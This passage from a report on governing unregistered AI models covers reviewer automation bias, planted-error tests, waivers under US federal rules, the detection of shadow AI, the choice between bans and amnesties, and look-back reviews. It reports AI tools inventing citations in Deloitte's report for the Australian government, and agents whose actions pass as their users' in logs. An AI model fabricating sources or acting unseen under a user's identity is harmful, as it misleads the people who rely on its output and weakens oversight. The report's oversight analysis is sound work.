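Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer doesn't remove automation bias. Those physicians all judged first, and they still gave up the right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they had been right and the AI wrong. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer straight away, so it can't show whether judging first helped. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a 2014 controlled trial by Sherbino and colleagues which found that "cognitive forcing" strategies, meant to make doctors think harder, did not reduce biases in diagnosis,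 though that was long before doctors had chatbots.

For an important output from an unregistered model, the approver can read the case file and write down a decision before opening the output. If the two differ, the approver could pass the case to a colleague who hasn't seen either answer. This takes as long as doing the work by hand, so it makes little sense for routine letters.

#### Checking against sources

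Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians whether the sources shown with each AI answer supported it. When the AI was wrong and no source seemed to support its answer, physicians who had initially been right kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support the wrong answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23.

The numbers are small, and a physician who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it. But the difference is large enough to justify caution about sources the model chose. A reviewer can open a real guideline, find the quoted sentence and miss the exception in the next paragraph. It is safer to start with the question and look for the answer in a source the model didn't choose, such as the full case file or a public register.

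A model's explanation is a poor substitute for this check. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect.

#### Fewer and better-chosen reviews

The evidence for reducing the number of reviews is indirect. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, and the reviewers He and colleagues studied didn't write more comments when their workload doubled. Neither study randomly assigned people to lighter and heavier workloads.

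Choosing which outputs to check could still greatly increase the number of errors caught. Suppose an approver receives 400 outputs a week, has time to check 40 properly, and 5% of the outputs are wrong. A random 40 would contain about two errors. If the approver could pick the 40 from a group in which 20% were wrong, they would contain about eight. In a survey of developers for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% said they already use AI to decide which changes deserve their attention.

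Such a choice can be wrong, and nobody would notice if all the errors were in the outputs that no one read. The approver should therefore use some of the reviews, perhaps 10 of the 40, to check a random sample of the remaining outputs. He and his colleagues recommend monitoring the code that people no longer read and deciding in advance which changes may skip human review. Outputs that the sign-off table assigns to a named approver shouldn't skip it.

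### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Planted errors measure whether reviewers notice mistakes, which approval rates can't do. A benefits office could run such a test as follows:

1. A specialist takes real closed cases and writes letters with known mistakes, such as a wrong amount or a missing fact.
2. A colleague mixes them with ordinary letters in the approvers' normal queue, at a rate of perhaps one in 50.
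3. The software blocks the planted letters from going out, even if an approver signs them.
4. The office counts how many planted errors the approvers caught and how many good letters they wrongly rejected.

The approvers should know that the office runs such tests, but not which letters are fake. The office should report the result for the whole team and compare it with the team's workload. If it used the test mainly to punish individuals, it would repeat the unfair blame that Green describes.

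A small test with planted errors gives only a rough estimate of how often approvers catch them. If approvers catch 18 of 30, the estimate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 42% to 75%. If they catch 120 of 200, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%. The planted errors also have to resemble the model's real ones. Approvers may catch nearly every wrong amount but almost no omissions, so the office should report a separate rate for each type of error. Realistic errors are hardest to write for an unregistered model because nobody knows what mistakes it usually makes.

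The same method could show whether people review an output differently when they know its model is unregistered, which none of the experiments above tested. A warning could make approvers more careful, or they could get used to it and click past it, as Claude Code's users may do with permission requests. An organisation could give approvers outputs with the same planted errors and randomly label half of the outputs "model not in the registry". If the label raised the catch rate from 30% to 45%, the test would need at least 160 planted errors in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

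## Urgent exceptions, undetected use and decisions already taken

Under the proposed sign-off table, an organisation needs a formal exception to act on some outputs of unregistered models. A formal exception is a recorded, time-limited permission to depart from a rule. Organisations also discover unregistered models after staff have acted on their outputs, when it's too late to ask for permission.

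### Using a model before validation is complete

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and its partner agencies accept that "an urgent business need" may require a bank to use a model before validation is complete. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations when deciding whether to use it, tell the relevant people about those limitations, and choose controls such as a cap on use or closer monitoring.

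These conditions are sensible but incomplete. The agencies don't say who should approve the early use or when it should end. They also assume the bank knows some of the model's limitations, whereas with an unregistered model it may know none. Because the guidance doesn't cover generative AI, applying the conditions to a chatbot is an inference.

M-25-21, the memorandum for US federal agencies, is more detailed. It lets an agency's chief AI officer waive one or more of the minimum practices for high-impact AI, but only for a specific application and after a written risk assessment. The officer must find that following a practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate the decision and must certify each year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must report the waiver's scope,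 justification and evidence to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) within 30 days, and must also publish a summary.

#### Few waivers, many reclassifications

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the minimum practices or stop using the AI. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Most inventories didn't mention waivers, and the article describes only one in use. The Energy Department had waived independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The department also lists the tool as not high-impact, in which case the tool didn't need a waiver.

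Several agencies instead reclassified their uses. The Energy Department changed two uses at another laboratory, including Microsoft's Copilot, to not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same for a records system. Some of these changes may be honest corrections. But FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that in July the border agency downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and erased the tool's risk-management entries. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026) reports that in August the government's human resources agency advised that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably isn't high-impact.

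An organisation that counts only its exceptions would miss all of these changes. It should also count each use that moves to a lower tier, and require a written reason for the move.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) now has a much broader waiver. Its chief AI officer can waive any requirement of a directive that took effect in September 2026, including its bans on particular uses. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the officer must consult relevant officials, document the technical and operational reasons, and stay within the law and government-wide policy. M-25-21's annual check therefore presumably still applies to waivers of that memo's minimum practices, but not to waivers of the department's additional bans.

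Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, objects that the officer can lift a ban with no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). His objection is persuasive because a written reason is a weak safeguard if nobody outside the office has to read it.

### What an exception should contain

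Suppose a provider withdraws the bank's complaints model at three days' notice because of a security fault. The bank has 300 complaints close to their deadline, and its clerks can handle only 180 by hand. The table shows an exception for the other 120. The example and the renewal limit are inferred, and the rest adapts the US rules and Bowman's criticism.

| Part | Where the idea comes from | What the bank writes |
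| --- | --- | --- |
| Reason | M-25-21's two grounds for a waiver | 120 customers would otherwise get a late answer |
| Scope | M-25-21 ties a waiver to one application | The replacement version, these 120 complaints, refunds up to £50 |
| Approver | M-25-21 doesn't let the chief AI officer delegate | The head of operational risk, not the head of complaints |
| Safeguards | SR 26-2 suggests limits and closer monitoring | A clerk reads each complaint before seeing the proposed refund; a second clerk rechecks ten a day |
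| End date | Bowman objects to waivers that never expire | 14 days, or when the 120 complaints are finished |
| Renewals | Inferred | None so far; one at most |

The reason for an exception has to be that the bank can't do the work another way. "The team is busy" isn't enough, because it would justify an exception every week. Here the exception covers only the complaints the clerks can't handle themselves, since the bank has no urgent reason to use the model on the rest.

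Counting renewals matters because a short exception can become permanent through repeated renewal. If the bank renewed this one 25 times, it would last 364 days, although no single approver would have agreed to more than two weeks. M-25-21's annual certification has the same weakness because an officer can certify the same waiver every year. After one renewal, the bank should validate the model or stop using it.

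Urgency rarely rules out all testing. The bank could run 50 closed complaints through the replacement in an afternoon. If the replacement made no mistakes, the bank could be 95% confident that its error rate was below about 6%. A test this small would catch a model that gets one in five refunds wrong, but it isn't good enough for normal use.

### How to find unregistered models

Nobody requests an exception for a model they want to hide or don't know about, so the organisation also has to look for unregistered models. Each of the usual methods misses many of them.

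| Method | What it can find | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network logs | Traffic from company devices to AI services | Personal phones, and models inside approved products |
| Purchasing records | Subscriptions, usage bills and expense claims | Free accounts, and AI added to a product the company already pays for |
| Code scans | Web addresses of AI services, access keys and model files in the company's code | Code pasted from a chatbot, and scripts kept outside the main code store |
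| Vendor questionnaires | Models inside purchased products | Models the vendor doesn't disclose, and changes after it has answered |
| Voluntary disclosure | The task, and which outputs staff acted on | People who fear punishment or don't realise they are using AI |

Vendor questionnaires can fail even when the customer is a large government department. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) lists "difficulty gathering technical information such as foundation models used" among its problems reviewing commercial software.

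Agents make network monitoring harder. An employee of Resilience, a cyber-risk company, points out in a TechRadar opinion article that an agent acts with its user's permissions, so an email it sends looks the same as one from the user. A log may then record that a clerk's account sent a refund letter, but not that an unregistered model wrote and sent it. Giving each agent its own account would help, but only for agents the organisation knows about.

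Of the five methods, only voluntary disclosure directly reveals what staff did with the outputs, which is information a look-back review requires.

Comparing two detection methods gives a rough estimate of how many uses both have missed. Suppose network logs show 40 unregistered uses and staff disclose 30, with 12 on both lists. The organisation knows of 58 uses (40 + 30 − 12). The logs include 12 of the 30 disclosed uses, or 40%. If they include 40% of all uses, there are about 100 in total (40 / 0.4), and about 42 are still unknown.

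The true number is probably higher. The calculation assumes that a use on one list is no more likely than any other use to be on the second, but a chatbot used secretly on a personal phone will probably be on neither.

### Do bans drive use out of sight?

Voluntary disclosure works only if people are willing to admit what they've done, and a common argument against bans is that they make people hide it. Goyal (2026), in the TechRadar article *Cracking down on shadow AI is making your business less secure*, argues that bans increase security risks and that prohibition "just pushes the behavior underground". Goyal cites a finding by the company Software AG that 46% of employees would keep using unapproved tools after a ban.

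The 46% figure comes from a September 2024 survey of 6,000 people in the US, the UK and Germany who work mainly at a desk or computer. Software AG's *Chasing Shadows* (2024) reports that 75% of such workers use AI and that more than half "of this group" use personal or other tools their company didn't issue. It also reports that half of those people would keep using the tools despite a ban. The 46% therefore seems to be a share of people who already use such tools.

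The press turned the 46% into a share of all workers. APMdigest's *Half of Employees Use Shadow AI* reports that "half of workers (46%)" would refuse to give up their tools, and Silicon's *Mass Phenomenon* gives 46% of "all workers", with 49% in Germany. If half of the 75% use non-company tools and 46% of those would continue, about 17% of all workers would continue. If half of *all* workers use such tools, as APMdigest reports, the share is 23%.

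The survey also asked about a hypothetical ban. Some people who say they would defy one would stop if their job were at risk, and some who promise to comply would keep using the tools. Companies may also allow tools that they didn't issue. The 46% is therefore poor evidence of what happens after a real ban. Taken at face value, it even suggests that a ban would stop about half of the people who use these tools.

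A ban can reduce total use while increasing hidden use. Suppose 100 employees use unapproved tools, 70 on company devices that log it and 30 on their own phones. If a ban leads 54 to stop and the other 46 to use their phones, total use falls by more than half, but hidden use rises from 30 people to 46. Whether the ban was worthwhile depends on how harmful each use is and what the organisation was doing with the logs.

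#### Fast registration

The argument for fast registration is that it gives employees one less reason to hide their AI use. In Software AG's survey, 33% used outside tools because their company didn't offer the ones they needed. But 53% preferred to choose their own tools, so a better official list wouldn't satisfy everyone. The consultancy KPMG says employees often choose shadow AI because it is faster, easier and less restrictive than official tools, and a three-month approval process wouldn't make the official route any faster.

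The TechRadar article also reports that unauthorised use fell by 89% at a healthcare system that replaced its AI ban with approved tools. It doesn't name the healthcare system or explain how the fall was measured. Part of the drop could come from reclassifying existing use as authorised. If 1,000 nurses use a chatbot without permission and the hospital then approves it, unauthorised use falls to zero even if no nurse does anything differently. The approval is still useful if it comes with tests and data protection, but the drop wouldn't show that staff had switched to safer tools.

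#### Amnesty and firm prohibition

An amnesty gives staff a short period to disclose past use without punishment. The organisation could allow 30 days and ask staff to name the tool, the task and any decisions that relied on the tool. Staff would have to stop high-harm uses at once but could continue low-harm ones while they waited for a decision. The organisation should promise to decide within, say, a week.

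The main argument against an amnesty is that it treats people who ignored the rule better than colleagues who obeyed it and worked more slowly. A second amnesty would be worse than the first, because staff would learn to wait for the next one. An amnesty also can't cancel the organisation's duties to other people, such as a claimant who got the wrong decision.

A firm ban makes the most sense where a single use can do serious harm. If a model ranks people for disability benefits, cutting the number of users from 100 to 46 protects many claimants, even if the remaining users are harder to find. A ban also suits a model that reviewers have refused, because staff can't claim that nobody has considered it. For meeting notes and first drafts, knowing about the use probably matters more than reducing it. A short list of banned uses, one amnesty and quick registration for everything else would therefore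 work better than a general ban. This judgement rests on weak evidence, since none of these sources compares similar organisations with and without a ban.

### Reviewing decisions already taken

An organisation that finds an unregistered model has to deal with past decisions as well as future ones. The order below is inferred, not taken from a published standard.

1. Find the affected decisions. Conversations, logs and staff's own accounts can identify them. If nobody can tell which decisions used the model, the review covers everything that the team decided in that period.
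2. Rank them by harm. Refusals and irreversible actions come first, especially if the time for an appeal is running out.
3. Repeat the work, by hand or with a registered model. People recheck every decision in the most harmful group and a random sample of the rest.
4. Correct the wrong decisions as soon as someone confirms them.
5. Notify the people affected, with the new decision and a way to challenge it.
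6. Register the model or retire it.

#### An example with 400 decisions

Suppose a benefits office learns that a team used an unregistered model to summarise files for 400 decisions, of which 40 were refusals and 360 were awards. Rereading every file would take 800 hours, at two hours each. The office rereads all 40 refusals and 90 randomly chosen awards, which takes 260 hours.

The reviewers, who haven't seen the summaries, find that 6 of the 40 refusals (15%) were wrong. They checked every refusal, so this rate has no sampling error. They also find mistakes in 4 of the 90 awards (4.4%).

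At that rate, about 16 of the 360 awards would be wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 36. The reviewers have already found four, so the 270 awards that nobody has reread probably contain about 12 more errors, and plausibly anywhere from 2 to 32. The office can't conclude that it has fixed the problem, and it can't apply the 4.4% rate to refusals, which had a much higher error rate.

If the sample had contained no errors, the office could have been 95% confident that at most 10 of the 360 awards were wrong. To be equally confident that no more than three were wrong, it would need an error-free sample of 189, over half the awards. Sampling is a reasonable way to decide whether a full review is worthwhile, but it cannot easily show that nobody was harmed. The office might decide in advance to reread all the awards if the sample contained two or more errors that left a claimant short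 of money.

Reviewers miss errors too. If they caught only 80% of the wrong awards, the best estimate would rise from 16 to 20.

The error rate also doesn't show that the model caused the mistakes. If the same team gets 4% of awards wrong without AI, a rate of 4.4% is no sign that the summaries made things worse. The office should still correct every error, but it needs to compare the rate with that of decisions made without the model before it blames the model.

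A registered model could process all 360 files with little effort, and people could then read the ones where its answer differs from the original decision. This helps find more errors, but it misses errors that both models make. The office should therefore choose its random sample first and have people check it without seeing either model's answer.

To register the model, the office also needs to test its summaries separately, because the look-back measures decisions by officers who may have noticed and corrected some of the model's mistakes. A model that leaves something important out of 20% of its summaries could still lead to an error rate of 4.4% in decisions.

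### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to review the system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, which applies to people who must meet obligations to receive welfare payments. After the report came out, a journalist told the department that the report cited works that did not exist. Letters released by DEWR (2025) show what the department had agreed to and what Deloitte did.

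The department had approved specific AI tools only for analysing computer code. Deloitte's letter to the Department of Finance describes a ChatGPT-based system that DEWR licensed and hosted. According to HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*, Deloitte also used MyAssist and ChatGPT to summarise legal proceedings and to complete and format citations. Deloitte acknowledged that these uses had probably contributed to the errors. The department's approval didn't cover them, so the tools were unregistered for this work, as this report uses the term. It is unclear from the letters whether Deloitte had approved them internally.

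Checking the registry would have revealed the unapproved use only if someone had disclosed it, and DEWR wrote that Deloitte had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI. Even with disclosure, approving the model might not have prevented the errors, because approved language models can also invent citations.

Output approval would probably have caught most of these errors. A reviewer who looked up each reference would have found that two works by one law academic didn't exist. Another reference was harder to check because the article was real, although its title was wrong. The journalist noted by email that the article argued against restrictive welfare conditions, while Deloitte had used it to support a point about software design. Someone had to read the article to notice this mismatch. In its apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes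 were not followed".

The correction resembled a look-back review. Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a check of the report, and the firm revised the citations and the summary of a court case. A new version with more than a dozen of the errors removed appeared on 3 October, according to the Canberra news site Region. Deloitte maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. DEWR asked Deloitte to return the final payment of A$97,587.11, about a fifth of the A$439,000 price given in Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). That article also reports that officials asked other departments whether they had concerns about Deloitte, which was sensible because the same habits could have affected other reports.

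The corrected report's methodology section recorded the approved tool but, according to HRD, not the tools linked to the errors. A reader could have concluded that Deloitte had used AI only with permission. DEWR's *AI Transparency Statement* now describes principles under which suppliers' use of AI must be transparent, agreed with the department and subject to suitable quality checks.

### A translation tool in immigration interviews

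US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using an AI translation tool in June 2025. FedScoop reports that the public inventory listed the tool as "pre-deployment" until the Department of Homeland Security updated it in July 2026. According to Bowman, ICE used the tool in immigration interviews during that time. The incorrect entry doesn't prove that ICE lacked internal approval, since an official could have approved the tool without anyone updating the inventory.

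Unlike in the Deloitte case, FedScoop reports no specific translation mistake, so the documented failure is in disclosure. An accurate registry would have fixed that, because anyone comparing the entry with the tool's actual use would have seen the mismatch, but it wouldn't have shown whether a particular answer was translated correctly.

An ordinary sign-off would have helped little with that either, because an officer who needs the tool usually can't judge its translation. If the tool turned "I can't go back" into "I won't go back", the officer would see a clear sentence with a different meaning. The revised DHS directive still forbids officials to rely solely on AI for decisions such as arrests, but MeriTalk reports that translation doesn't count as relying on AI in this sense. A mistranslated answer could therefore influence a decision without violating the ban.

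To check past interviews, ICE would need a qualified interpreter to listen to a sample of the original recordings. If ICE kept only the translated text, nobody could do this check.
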